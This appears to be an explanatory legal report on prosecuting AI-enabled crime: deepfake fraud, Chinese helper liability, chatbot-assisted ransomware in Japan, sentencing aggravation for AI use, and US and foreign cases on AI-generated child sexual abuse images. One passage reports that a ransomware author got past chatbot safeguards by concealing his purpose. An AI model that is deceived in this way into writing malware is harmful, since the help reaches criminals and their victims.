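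The Hong Kong government told legislators that the fraudsters had fabricated a conference and recorded it in advance, while ETC Journal (2025) describes a deepfake meeting conducted in real time. The government's account is more reliable, and it would mean the fraudsters needed less advanced technology than many reports implied.

Police investigated the Arup fraud as obtaining property by deception, an offence that plainly covers it, but they have had difficulty finding the people responsible. In June 2024, Hong Kong's security chief, Chris Tang, said that police had solved only one of the city's three deepfake video scams since 2023, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*. The solved case was the HK$200,000 loan fraud, not Arup. In August 2025, ETC Journal found that nobody had been publicly identified or sentenced in the Arup case, and no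 conviction appears to have been reported since.

The money went to five bank accounts. Accounts like these are often in the names of money mules, people who lent or sold them. Mules leave records with a bank, so they are usually easier to find than whoever staged the call.

### People who supply accounts and technical help

Mainland China has an offence designed for such people. Article 287-2 of the Criminal Law, in force since November 2015, punishes anyone who knows that others are using information networks to commit crimes and helps them with internet access, hosting, technical support, advertising or payments. The offence applies only in serious circumstances and carries a maximum of three years in prison. If a company commits it, the court fines the company and punishes the individuals responsible. Someone whose conduct also amounts to a more serious crime, such as complicity in fraud,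 faces the heavier penalty.

Chinese courts and prosecutors issued a joint interpretation in 2019 that explains what counts as serious. Helping three or more people is enough, as is handling payments above 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) or earning more than 10,000 yuan. The interpretation also allows a court to infer knowledge from facts such as continuing after a regulator's warning, charging clearly abnormal prices or supplying programs made specifically for crime, unless other evidence contradicts the inference.

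This makes it easier to convict a helper than it is under American complicity rules. Prosecutors don't have to show that the helper wanted the fraud to succeed or knew exactly whom it would target. In 2021 they charged almost 130,000 people with the offence, more than for any other crime except dangerous driving and theft. Many had only sold or lent bank cards and phone cards.

The wording could also cover a programmer who maintains face-swapping software for a fraud ring while knowing what it does. It would be much harder to apply to the company whose general-purpose model the programmer built on, because knowing that some unidentified users may commit crimes is different from knowing that a particular customer is committing them.

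The fraudsters themselves face much longer sentences under China's ordinary fraud offence, which applies whether a voice is cloned or imitated by a person. The sentencing range depends largely on the amount of money involved. For fraud by phone or internet, 3,000 yuan is enough for a conviction, with up to three years in prison. At 30,000 yuan the range rises to between three and ten years, and at 500,000 yuan to ten years or more, up to life.

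### Malware written with chatbots

Malware cases differ from fraud cases because a person can commit the crime before anyone loses money. In October 2024, the Tokyo District Court convicted Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old from Kawasaki, of creating a computer virus. It sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four, so he would avoid prison if he committed no further offence in that time.

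Hayashi had no professional background in computing. In 2023 he used several publicly available chatbots to help him write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. He told police that he wanted to make money from it. Investigators did not report any attack using the program, but he was still convicted. Since 2011, Japan's Penal Code has made it a crime to create, without good reason, a program that makes other people's computers act against their users' wishes, if the creator intends it to run on those computers. The offence is complete once the program exists, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

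Japanese prosecutors did not charge the companies behind the chatbots and don't appear to have explained why. Two likely legal reasons are that a provider releasing a general-purpose chatbot does not intend to run a virus on anyone's computer, and that Hayashi reportedly got past the safeguards by concealing what he was doing.

The Winny case would also have made a charge of aiding difficult. Isamu Kaneko wrote Winny, a file-sharing program that many people used to copy films and music illegally, and prosecutors accused him of aiding copyright infringement. The Supreme Court upheld his acquittal in 2011. It held that someone who distributes software with lawful uses is an aider only if he knows of and accepts either a specific infringement that is about to happen or already under way, or a high probability that more than an exceptional few of the software's users will infringe. Most chatbot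 users do not write ransomware, so the makers of general models are in a stronger position than Kaneko was.

In other malware and hacking cases, the suspects were also users of AI tools. In late 2023 Chinese police arrested four people over a ransomware attack on a company in Hangzhou. Xinhua reported that the suspects admitted using ChatGPT to improve the program. In February 2025 Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 over unauthorised access to the systems of Rakuten Mobile, a telephone company. ChatGPT had allegedly helped them improve the program they used. The boys were accused of the intrusion and the fraud that followed, not of using a chatbot.

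### Does using AI lead to a longer sentence?

Most countries have no rule that requires a longer sentence when a fraudster uses AI, but Taiwan and Italy are exceptions. Since 2023, Taiwan's Criminal Code has treated fraud as aggravated when the offender uses computer synthesis or other technology to make false images, sound or electronic records of another person. The sentence is one to seven years, compared with a maximum of five for ordinary fraud. Because the wording refers to another person, it may not cover a romance scammer who generates the face of an invented woman.

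Italy's rule is broader. Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October that year, added the use of AI to the aggravating circumstances that can apply to any crime. Using AI can raise a sentence by up to a third, but only if the AI was an insidious means of committing the crime, made it harder for the victim or the authorities to defend against the crime, or made the consequences worse. Cloning a relative's voice to ask for money would probably qualify, while using a chatbot to correct the spelling in a fraudulent email probably would not.

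American prosecutors have sought similar results without a special rule. In 2024 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, told them to seek longer sentences where AI made a crime significantly more dangerous or serious. The federal sentencing guidelines, which score the facts of a crime and use the score to recommend a prison range, had no adjustment for AI when Smith was sentenced. They added two levels to the score for "sophisticated means", which could cover a carefully hidden bot network or a convincing deepfake. A loss of between $3.5 million and $9.5 million, such as Smith's, adds eighteen levels. AI can therefore affect a sentence far more by helping a fraudster steal more money than by making the method more sophisticated.

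Under Chinese rules from 2016, courts are to punish phone and internet fraud more severely, within the sentencing range set by the amount involved, when the offender poses as a state official or uses covert technical means such as phishing links. The rules predate generative AI, but a court could arguably count a face swap as covert technical means.

Hong Kong judges can increase a sentence because a type of crime has become common. In July 2026, six Malaysian men received 40 to 53 months in prison for a phone fraud that took about HK$5.87 million from 43 people, after the judge had added a third to their sentences because such fraud was rampant, according to 香港中通社's *6名馬來西亞人在香港電話詐騙被判囚40至53個月* (2026). That case did not involve AI, but prosecutors could ask for the same increase in a deepfake case if they showed the fraud was equally widespread.

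## Why do US courts treat making and possessing generated child abuse images differently?

Prosecutors accuse Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Holmen, Wisconsin, of using an image generator to make child sexual abuse material that depicts no real child. Unlike the defendants in the American fraud cases, he could argue that the Constitution protected his alleged conduct, and so far he has defeated one of the four charges against him. The courts have let prosecutors pursue him for making the images and for sending some to a teenager, but not for keeping them at home.

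### The case against Steven Anderegg

In October 2023, Meta reported an Instagram account to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, because it had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated CSAM in a direct message. The sender had also told the minor that he made the images by typing prompts into Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that anyone can download and run at home. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, federal appeals judge Lee (2026) describes how officers then linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home, laptop and phones.

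Prosecutors allege that he adapted the software on his laptop to make the images. The Independent reports that investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many of them CSAM. On 15 May 2024 a grand jury indicted him for producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and for transferring obscene material to a minor under 16, a 15-year-old boy. The four counts together carried five to 70 years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*.

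Prosecutors charged Anderegg under an obscenity statute, not the federal child pornography statutes, although Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said when announcing the charges that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". At the appeal hearing, prosecutors conceded that the charged images do not show an actual child and cannot be linked to one. That concession determined which Supreme Court precedents applied.

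### The Supreme Court's decisions and the 2003 statute

American law has two separate reasons for banning sexual material. One is obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it appeals, taken as a whole and by community standards, to a prurient interest in sex; depicts, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct defined by state law; and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

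In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court made an exception for the home. Officers had found three reels of obscene film in a man's house, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Court overturned the conviction because Georgia had "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house" which books to read or films to watch. Later cases kept the exception narrow, holding that people have no right to sell obscene material, or to import it or carry it across state lines even for their own use.

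The other reason is the protection of children. *New York v. Ferber* (1982) concerned a man who had sold two films of young boys to an undercover police officer. The Court held that states could ban such material whether or not it was obscene, because making it involves abusing a child, its circulation prolongs the harm, and its sale gives people a motive to make more. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to ban possession at home as well, in a case where police had found four photographs of adolescents in Osborne's house. The Court reasoned that Ohio was trying to destroy a market that exploited children, not to protect Osborne's mind, and could act against that market at every stage, including purchase.

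In 1996 Congress widened the definition of child pornography to include any image that "appears to be" of a minor, even one made entirely on a computer. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry challenged the law, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Court struck that part of it down. *Ferber* and *Osborne* depended on harm to the children in the pictures, and making a wholly virtual image does no such harm. The government could not defend the law as a ban on obscenity either, because prosecutors did not have to prove that an image was obscene.

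Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime to produce, distribute, receive or possess an obscene image of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct, even if the minor does not exist. The Senate report on the bill assumed that realistic computer-made images would stay prohibitively expensive for the foreseeable future, so most offenders would go on photographing real children. Hall and Carpenter (2026) quote that passage in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, written for a defendant in a later case, and observe that almost anyone can now make such images cheaply and easily.

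Congress also extended the child pornography statutes to images that are virtually indistinguishable from images of a real minor, but a defendant has a complete defence if he shows that no actual minor was used. Given the government's concession, Anderegg would have had that defence, which probably explains why prosecutors chose section 1466A.

None of these decisions had dealt with possessing an obscene image of an invented child at home. The question was whether such an image is more like the films in *Stanley* or the photographs in *Osborne*.

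### The ruling on possession

Anderegg argued that *Stanley* protected both making and possessing the images at home. On 13 February 2025 Judge James Peterson, of the federal court for western Wisconsin, accepted the argument only for possession. He dismissed that count and kept the other three, according to a National Association of Attorneys General article on the law of AI-generated CSAM. Peterson found the statute unconstitutional "as applied", meaning only on the facts of Anderegg's case, so prosecutors could still use it against someone who possessed such images outside the home.

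The government appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana. On 25 August 2026, three judges unanimously upheld the dismissal. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the full opinion, in which Judge Lee addresses the government's arguments one by one.

The government first tried to distinguish *Stanley*. Section 1466A requires a link to interstate commerce, and prosecutors planned to prove that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. They argued that the charge therefore concerned more than possession at home. Lee answered that most federal crimes include such a link because Congress has no general power to punish crime, and that the link has little to do with why the conduct is wrong. The films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too,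 and the government had conceded that it would rely only on possession in the home for this count.

It also argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material showing adults. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court had written that the government may not punish mere possession of obscene material "involving adults". Lee read that phrase as distinguishing ordinary obscenity from images of real children. The reasoning in *Stanley* depended on where the man kept his films, not on who appeared in them.

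The remaining question was whether some other interest was strong enough to override the protection, as the Court had found in *Osborne*. The government offered several, the first of which was preventing grooming. Abusers show sexual images to children to persuade them to take part in similar acts, and a generated image may work as well as a photograph. Lee accepted that abusers do this, but the Supreme Court had already rejected the same argument in *Free Speech Coalition*, saying that the state can't ban material for adults just because it might reach children.

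Prosecutors also argued that such images might normalise sexual activity with children and so lead to abuse. The Court had rejected this argument in 2002 because the connection between the images and any later crime was too remote, though it left room for the government to prove "a significantly stronger, more direct connection". Lee compared the government's 2001 and 2025 briefs and found that the government had repeated its old arguments without that proof.

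The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. A 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9 per cent of people convicted of possessing child pornography had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence, but this doesn't establish whether the images caused the conduct. In 2012 the commission reported that most research did not find that viewing such material causes sexual offences in the absence of other risk factors.

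The government claimed a third interest, arguing that banning possession of virtual images would shrink the market for real ones. The Court had found this implausible in 2002, reasoning that few people would risk prison by abusing a child to make a real image if buyers accepted virtual ones as equivalent.

The government's last argument was about proof, and improving technology has strengthened it. If generated images look real, a defendant with photographs of real children can claim that a computer made them, and investigators may waste time looking for children who don't exist. Lee recognised the difficulty, but the Supreme Court had already considered it and held that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech. He admitted to "some misgivings" about applying a decision nearly 25 years old, but lower courts must follow Supreme Court precedent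 until the Court changes it.

The government had one distinction that the Seventh Circuit's opinion does not fully answer. The 1996 law had no obscenity requirement, so in *Free Speech Coalition* the justices weighed the government's reasons against speech that the First Amendment protects everywhere, while obscene images have no protection outside the home. The Seventh Circuit treated the rejection of those reasons as settling both situations, which is a cautious way for a lower court to read the case. The Supreme Court has never weighed them against the narrower right to keep obscene material at home, and it might reach a different conclusion.

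### Two judges ask for new guidance

Two of the three judges who ruled for Anderegg said they would welcome new guidance from the Supreme Court, in a concurrence that Lee wrote and Judge Joshua Kolar joined. They noted that some justices had foreseen the problem in 2002. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote then that if technology ever made it impossible to prove that images showed real children, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of otherwise lawful speech. The concurrence says that, according to some experts, technology may have reached that point.

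The judges cited the burden on investigators as evidence. That burden has grown quickly. According to figures collected by the National Association of Attorneys General, NCMEC received about 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023 and 400,000 in 2025, of which it identified more than 182,000 as actionable. The totals include attempts to upload existing CSAM to AI services and text prompts asking for it, so they are not counts of generated images. Offenders may also edit photographs of real abuse to look computer-generated.

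The concurrence adds an argument the government had not made. Researchers found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If demand for generated images creates demand for real ones to train on, the market reasoning in *Osborne* might apply after all. This is a better argument than the one the Court rejected in 2002, which assumed that virtual images would compete with real ones. The argument would require evidence that people who build these models seek out abuse images rather than collecting them by accident among billions of other pictures. Lee acknowledged that the record in Anderegg's case did not contain enough evidence to decide the question.

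In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Calvert (2026) also argues that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. The government normally has 90 days to ask the Court to hear a case. In this case the deadline was 23 November 2026, though a justice can extend it by up to 60 days. By early December there appeared to be no public report of a petition to the Court or a request for the Seventh Circuit to rehear the case.

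### The charges that remain

Anderegg is still charged with producing, distributing and transferring the images. He has not been convicted, and no trial date appears to have been announced. The production and distribution counts each carry five to twenty years in prison, so he faces a five-year minimum if convicted of either, even without the possession count.

For someone who generates images on his own computer, making and possessing them are almost the same act, because the file is on the disk as soon as the model produces it, so the ruling helps such a defendant less than it seems to. It also helps little with downloaded images, since receiving them is a separate crime under section 1466A. It matters most when investigators find obscene virtual images in a home and can't prove how they got there.

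The distinction between making and possessing could be challenged. *Stanley* was about reading and watching, and the Supreme Court has refused to extend it to acquiring obscene material from other people. The Court has not decided whether *Stanley* protects a person who makes obscene images alone at home and shows them to nobody. Peterson rejected Anderegg's argument that it does, and the Seventh Circuit did not consider the argument because only the possession count was on appeal. Anderegg could raise it on appeal if a jury convicts him of production.

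The protection is also limited to the home itself. In January 2026, in *United States v. Yener*, a federal judge in Florida followed Peterson's reasoning but refused to dismiss a possession charge. The images were on a phone, and investigators had found the evidence on the defendant at a diner and in a storage unit. The judge declined to treat a phone outside the home as the equivalent of a house. Most people carry their phones everywhere, so many defendants would be unprotected.

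### Cases with a different result

A court in Ohio reached the opposite conclusion about possession. Cody Prater asked the judge to dismiss his charges on First Amendment grounds, but the judge ruled that the Constitution does not protect receiving or possessing obscene AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In early February 2026 a jury convicted Prater on four counts of receiving and possessing both real and generated material, according to the Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*. He faced between 15 and 40 years in prison on some of the charges. His sentence does not appear to have been reported.

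The Seventh Circuit's decision came six months later and does not bind courts in Ohio, which is in the Sixth Circuit. If the Sixth Circuit upheld Prater's conviction for possessing the generated images at home, two appeals courts would disagree, and such disagreements are one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes a case. But Prater also had videos of real children, so his appeal might not change his punishment much.

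Eddie Seaton's case is sometimes compared with Anderegg's, though it did not involve AI. Officers found three anime images of minors on his computer in Arkansas, and a jury convicted him of receiving them under section 1466A. It also convicted him of possessing child pornography, based on images recovered from deleted files. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), three Eighth Circuit judges upheld both convictions. They held that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional, and that *Free Speech Coalition* concerned a law with no obscenity requirement.

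The rulings in Seaton's and Anderegg's cases conflict less than they seem to. Seaton was convicted of receiving the images, which *Stanley* does not protect, and the Eighth Circuit did not discuss *Stanley*. It relied on its own 2019 decision in *United States v. Buie*, which upheld the possession part of section 1466A against the claim that it was unconstitutional in every case. The Seventh Circuit held only that this part was unconstitutional in Anderegg's case, so both rulings can be right.

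The Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the case in December 2025, and Seaton asked the Supreme Court to take it on 5 March 2026. Three weeks later the government's solicitor general waived its right to respond unless the Court asked for a response (Sauer, 2026, *Waiver*). Governments often do this with petitions they expect to fail. It is unclear whether the Court has since ruled. The petition would be a poor test of the law on AI, because Hall and Carpenter argued that crude drawings deserve more protection than realistic computer-generated images.

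Other defendants never raised the constitutional question, or had little reason to. In August 2024, Anthaney O'Connor of Anchorage, Alaska, contacted law enforcement to report an airman's sexual interest in children. The messages he handed over led officers to search his own phone, where they found CSAM and a claim that he could use photographs of real children to make virtual reality versions. Some of the images he possessed were AI-generated. He pleaded guilty to one count of receiving child pornography, and a judge sentenced him to 5.8 years in prison and 20 years of supervised release. The airman received ten years, according to the Justice Department's *Anchorage man sentenced to 5 years for receiving child pornography*.

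The judge said that consumers drive the CSAM industry and stressed the need to deter others. This is the reasoning of *Osborne*, and it fits a conviction for receiving images of real children. Prosecutors did not have to prove that any generated image was obscene.

In June 2026 a jury in Springfield, Missouri, convicted Koppenhaver of receiving child pornography and of producing obscene images with AI. He had used an image-generation website to depict adult celebrities as minors, according to the Justice Department (2026). The child pornography in the case all showed real children, and as with Prater and O'Connor, that material alone would have supported a serious sentence. A right to possess the generated images at home would not have helped him, because he was convicted of making them.

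### Altered photographs of real children

*Stanley* is also unlikely to help a defendant who uses a photograph of a real child. People used to edit innocent photographs by hand to place a child in a sexual scene, which lawyers call morphing. An AI tool can do this in seconds from a picture on social media. The 1996 law banned morphed images in a separate provision, which the Court left in place in *Free Speech Coalition* because nobody had challenged it. The Court remarked that morphed images "implicate the interests of real children" and are therefore closer to *Ferber*.

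Lower courts have mostly followed that remark. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), for example, the Fifth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not protect a man who had put his grandchildren's faces on pornographic images of adults. Such images harm the identifiable child's reputation and privacy, even though no one abused the child to make them. On this reasoning, prosecutors need not prove obscenity and can charge possession at home, as *Osborne* allows.

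The boundary is less clear when a model happens to generate a face that resembles a real child. Image models learn from photographs of real people, and the National Association of Attorneys General says it is an open question whether that alone can make a generated image an identifiable depiction of an existing child. Anderegg's prosecutors avoided this question by conceding that no one could link his images to an actual child.

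### New laws in the states

At least thirty states had amended their child pornography laws to cover AI-generated content by July 2026, according to the association. Alabama's and Arkansas's laws require an image to be "virtually indistinguishable" from a real minor, while California's covers AI-generated material that depicts what "appears to be" a person under 18. Texas has made it a separate felony to use a child's image with intent to train a model to produce CSAM.

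These laws have the same constitutional limits as the federal one. A state can punish making or sharing obscene images of invented children, but *Stanley* is an obstacle to convicting someone for keeping them at home. *Free Speech Coalition* is a stronger obstacle to a law that covers invented children without requiring obscenity. State courts do not have to follow the Seventh Circuit, but they must follow the Supreme Court decisions it relied on.

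The first indictment under Arizona's law raises few of these difficulties. The law took effect in September 2025 and punishes AI-generated images the same way as photographs of real abuse. In May 2026 prosecutors in Maricopa County announced that a grand jury had indicted William Powderly, a 44-year-old from Chandler, on ten counts of sexual exploitation of a minor. *Arizona indicts man for using AI to create child sex abuse images* (MacDonald-Evoy, 2026) reports that two of the images allegedly used AI to put a real child's face on another young person's body. These are morphed images, the kind courts have been most willing to treat like photographs. Powderly has not been convicted.

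A Wisconsin case may test a state law more directly. In January 2026 prosecutors in Waukesha County charged Aidan Brewis, a 20-year-old from Illinois, with three counts of possession under a law that covers virtual images. *Illinois man charged under Wisconsin AI child porn law* (Ramirez, 2026) reports that his defence has challenged the law on constitutional grounds. Prosecutors allege he used an AI generator and photographs. If the photographs show identifiable children, the decisions on morphing would favour the state. If the children are invented and he kept the images at home, his lawyers can rely on the same precedents as Anderegg's.

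The ENFORCE Act, which the Senate passed in December 2025, would apply to section 1466A several rules that already cover child pornography offences, including sex offender registration and no time limit on prosecution. The House had not acted on it by August 2026. A second bill, still in committee in July, would abolish the defence that no actual minor was used. Neither bill would override the ruling in Anderegg's case, because Congress can't remove a constitutional right by statute.

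### The developer of the image model

Prosecutors charged only Anderegg, not Stability AI, the British company that released Stable Diffusion. The Justice Department's announcement mentions the software only as the tool he used. He ran it on his own laptop, so the company did not receive his prompts or see the images.

Under US complicity law, prosecutors would have had to prove that the company wanted Anderegg to succeed, and releasing the model to the public does not show that. They also could not easily have charged the company with producing the images itself, because section 1466A punishes only those who do so knowingly.

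Developers could also be charged over the training data mentioned in the concurrence, since federal law bans possession of real CSAM whatever the purpose. But that offence also requires knowledge, and developers typically collect training images automatically and in enormous numbers. Prosecutors would need evidence that someone at the company knew the material was there and kept it.

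## How have courts outside the United States punished generated child abuse images?

In most other legal systems, prosecutors could have charged Steven Anderegg with both making and possessing the images whether or not any child in them was real, because the offence depends on what the image shows. Courts can still consider the absence of a real child at sentencing, and punishments in the early cases have ranged from a community order to eighteen years in prison.

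### Laws that define the offence by the image

In England and Wales, the *Protection of Children Act 1978* makes it a crime to take or make an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child. Parliament added the second term in 1994, when people had begun to edit scanned photographs on home computers. Section 7 defines a pseudo-photograph as any image "made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever" that appears to be a photograph. The solicitor Helen Holder explains that the law treats an image as showing a child if that is the main impression, even if some physical features are an adult's. Making such an image carries up to ten years in prison. A cartoon or other image that doesn't look like a photograph can fall under a separate offence of possessing a "prohibited image", which carries up to three years.

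Section 163.1 of Canada's Criminal Code covers visual representations of someone who "is or is depicted as being" under 18 and engaged in explicit sexual activity. In a Quebec Court of Appeal judgment, Healy (2026) lists four offences under the section: making, distributing, possessing and accessing the material. Making and distributing carry up to fourteen years in prison. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001) that the definition includes imaginary people, but made an exception for expressive material that one person creates alone and keeps strictly for private use.

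Australia's federal Criminal Code has similar wording. Its definition of child abuse material includes a depiction of "a representation of a person" who is, or appears to be, under 18. Using the internet to access or share such material is punishable by up to fifteen years in prison.

South Korea's Act on the Protection of Children and Youth Against Sex Offenses covers sexual material depicting real minors, as well as people or representations that viewers would clearly recognise as minors. The Act treats people as minors until 1 January of the year they turn 19, according to a translation published by Global Child Exploitation Policy. The minimum sentence is five years in prison for producing the material and one year for possessing it.

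### Where European countries differ

The European Union sets only minimum standards. Its 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to criminalise "realistic images" of a child engaged in sexually explicit conduct. But a state may exempt someone who makes such images and keeps them solely for private use, as long as they were made without pornographic material showing a real person and there is no risk that they will spread. If a model's training data included photographs of real abuse, a prosecutor could argue that the exemption doesn't apply, but the directive doesn't settle the point.

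National laws vary within these limits. Germany punishes possession of a realistic virtual image, while its offence of producing material for one's own use covers only images of actual events. Someone who generates a realistic image and saves it can still be punished for possessing it. Italy's Criminal Code punishes virtual images made from pictures of minors, but with a penalty one third lower than for real ones. Cyprus passed a law in April 2025 that names AI-generated material. Its sponsor said this made Cyprus the first EU member to regulate the subject, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus criminalises AI-generated child pornography* (2025).

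The EU is replacing its 2011 directive. A working draft from the Council of the EU (2024) extended "realistic images" to "reproductions or representations", and negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 22 June 2026. European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) says the new directive will raise the maximum penalties for several offences and give victims longer to report abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images online, expects it to close gaps between national laws that offenders have exploited (Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026)). Parliament's civil liberties committee was due to endorse the deal in November, according to EPP Group's *Justice for child sexual abuse victims must not expire*. The 2011 rules still apply until Parliament and the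 Council formally adopt the new text and member states change their own laws.

Two Council of Europe treaties, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and the Lanzarote Convention on child sexual abuse, reach further. The Council is separate from the EU and has more members. In June 2026 the committees that oversee the treaties agreed that the definitions in both already include fully synthetic images of children who don't exist. But a country can join either treaty while reserving the right not to criminalise some of these images. The Council of Europe's *Joint statement on AI-generated or altered child sexual exploitation* (2026) encourages governments to review those reservations, since AI has made the images far more realistic and numerous.

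### Cases that also involved real abuse material or other crimes

In the first Canadian sentence for deepfake child sexual abuse material, the judge gave a separate term for each offence. Steven Larouche, 61, of Sherbrooke, Quebec, pleaded guilty to possessing more than 545,000 files, making some of them available to others, and producing more than 86,000 files with deepfake software. He had put new faces on children in existing recordings of abuse. According to *R. c. Larouche* (Cour du Québec, 2023), the 86,000 files came largely from seven videos, because the software saved every frame as a separate picture.

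Prosecutors wanted six years for the deepfakes alone, to deter others from using the technology. The defence asked for twenty months and argued that nobody had abused a child to make the new videos. Judge Benoit Gagnon imposed three and a half years. He agreed there had been no new assault, but found that Larouche had violated the children's sexual integrity again. He also noted that each altered file had a new digital fingerprint, so police could no longer find it by checking their database of known images. Investigators discovered the deepfakes only because they recognised the original series and noticed something odd about the picture quality.

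Gagnon called the technology chilling but said it deserved no special treatment at sentencing. He thought it would be an error of law to impose a disproportionate sentence merely to deter others, and there was no evidence that Larouche had shared the deepfakes or planned to. He also said future offenders could not expect leniency by claiming they had only tinkered with existing pictures.

The judge added four and a half years for possession. The thirty months for making files available ran at the same time, for a total of eight years, or five years and eleven months after credit for time in custody. Global News' *Quebec man gets prison time for creating AI-generated child pornography* reports that police also found the real name, home town and school of one girl whose abuse the collection documented over seven years. The judge treated this as a serious aggravating factor, though it was unrelated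 to AI.

It is harder to tell how much of Hugh Nelson's eighteen-year sentence was for generated images. Nelson, a 27-year-old from Bolton in north-west England, used 3D character software with AI functions to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images. Some customers sent him pictures of children they knew, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Paedophile Hugh Nelson who made AI child abuse images* (2024). He earned about £5,000 in eighteen months and gave other images away.

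Nelson pleaded guilty to sixteen charges, all listed in the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who used AI technology to create child sexual abuse images jailed*. Twelve were for making, possessing or distributing illegal material. Three were for encouraging the rape of a child under 13, in messages to three different people, and one was for attempting to cause a child to engage in sexual activity. The messages would have been criminal even if he had never made an image. They probably account for much of his sentence, because the maximum for encouraging such a rape is life imprisonment, compared with ten years for making an indecent image.

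At Bolton Crown Court in October 2024, Judge Martin Walsh also gave Nelson a further six years on extended licence, meaning supervision after release. LBC's *Paedophile who made £5k from creating AI child abuse images* reports that Walsh told Nelson it was impossible to say whether his images had led anyone to abuse a child, but that he had intended to encourage others to do so.

Australia's early sentences also cover both real and generated material. In March 2024, in the first case of its kind in Tasmania, a court sentenced a 48-year-old man to two years in prison over a collection of hundreds of files, some of them AI-generated. The sentence was for the whole collection, so it gives little indication of what the penalty would have been for the AI images alone.

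### Sentences mainly for generated images

In September 2023 the Busan District Court sentenced a man in his forties to two and a half years in prison. He had used an image generator on his laptop to make about 360 images, none of which showed a real child. Police confiscated them before he could distribute any. The Asia Business Daily's *Man in His 40s Sentenced to 2 Years and 6 Months* describes this as the first South Korean conviction for making child exploitation material with AI.

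At trial, the man questioned whether the Act covered pictures of fictional children. Prosecutors argued that the definition should include sexual behaviour by "virtual humans", according to Bae and Yeung of CNN. The court agreed, relying on a Constitutional Court ruling that computer-generated images count if people could mistake them for real minors. The man had told police he did not intend to distribute the images (The Asia Business Daily's *40s Man Producing AI Child Sexual Exploitation Material*), but production is an offence even without distribution.

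He also faced charges that did not involve AI, for distributing 816 leaked photographs of models and possessing 608 illicit recordings of adults. But the five-year minimum for production probably shaped the sentence more than those charges did. Prosecutors asked for exactly five years, and Korean judges may halve a minimum term where there are mitigating circumstances, which gives two and a half years.

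In July 2024, a court in Melbourne sentenced a man to thirteen months for offences that included generating almost 800 child abuse images. His sentence was less than half as long as the one in Busan, though the case involved more than twice as many images. Australian law sets no five-year minimum for this conduct, so the difference may reflect the statutes more than how seriously the two judges regarded the crime.

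The lightest sentences involved no prison. Marc-Antoine Charlebois, a 25-year-old from Drummondville, Quebec, had 235 generated files that showed no real person. His parents had reported him to the authorities, and a judge ordered him to serve nine months at home, according to CIRICS's *9 months in prison at home*. His phone also held 1,500 images of real girls, though it is unclear whether any were illegal. In Scotland, a Paisley man named Bergman, who had made child abuse images with an AI app, received an eighteen-month community order and a place on the sex offenders register (COPFS's *Paisley man made child abuse images using artificial intelligence app*).

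The fairest comparison is between Larouche and Charlebois, since Quebec courts sentenced both. Larouche received three and a half years for producing deepfakes from recordings of real victims, while Charlebois received nine months, served at home, for possessing images of invented ones. Producing the files and using real victims both point towards a longer sentence, so we can't tell from these cases how much the use of a real child adds by itself.

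The line between producing and possessing also affects English sentences. For the most serious category of image, the sentencing guideline sets a starting point of six years for production and one year for possession. It treats simple downloading as possession, even though downloading counts as "making" under the 1978 Act. Generating an image from a prompt is closer to production because it creates an image that did not exist before, although it may take no more effort than a download.

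### Pictures of children the defendant knew

In March 2026 the Limassol District Court announced Cyprus's first conviction over AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Two young defendants admitted creating and spreading the material. The court imposed several prison terms, suspended them all because of the defendants' age, and made orders to support their rehabilitation, according to Politis' *First AI-Linked Child Abuse Case Ends in Conviction in Cyprus*.

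The court heard the case in private, so the pictures' origins are not public. But the court said in its judgment that the defendants "chose to act against individuals" who had never provoked them, which suggests that the defendants used real people's likenesses. It called the conduct "unacceptable, antisocial and utterly selfish", Cyprus Mail's *First conviction for AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports.

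A Cypriot case without AI led to a harsher sentence. A man who had acquired and possessed abuse material on his laptop received concurrent prison terms of up to thirty months, and an appeal court upheld them when the Attorney General sought longer ones (Politis' *Appeal Court Upholds Sentence in Child Abuse Images Case*). The court in the Limassol case cited the defendants' youth, not the technology, as its reason for not imprisoning them. The Council of Europe committees similarly recommended that June that states deal with children who make such images mainly through education and therapy, with prosecution as a last resort.

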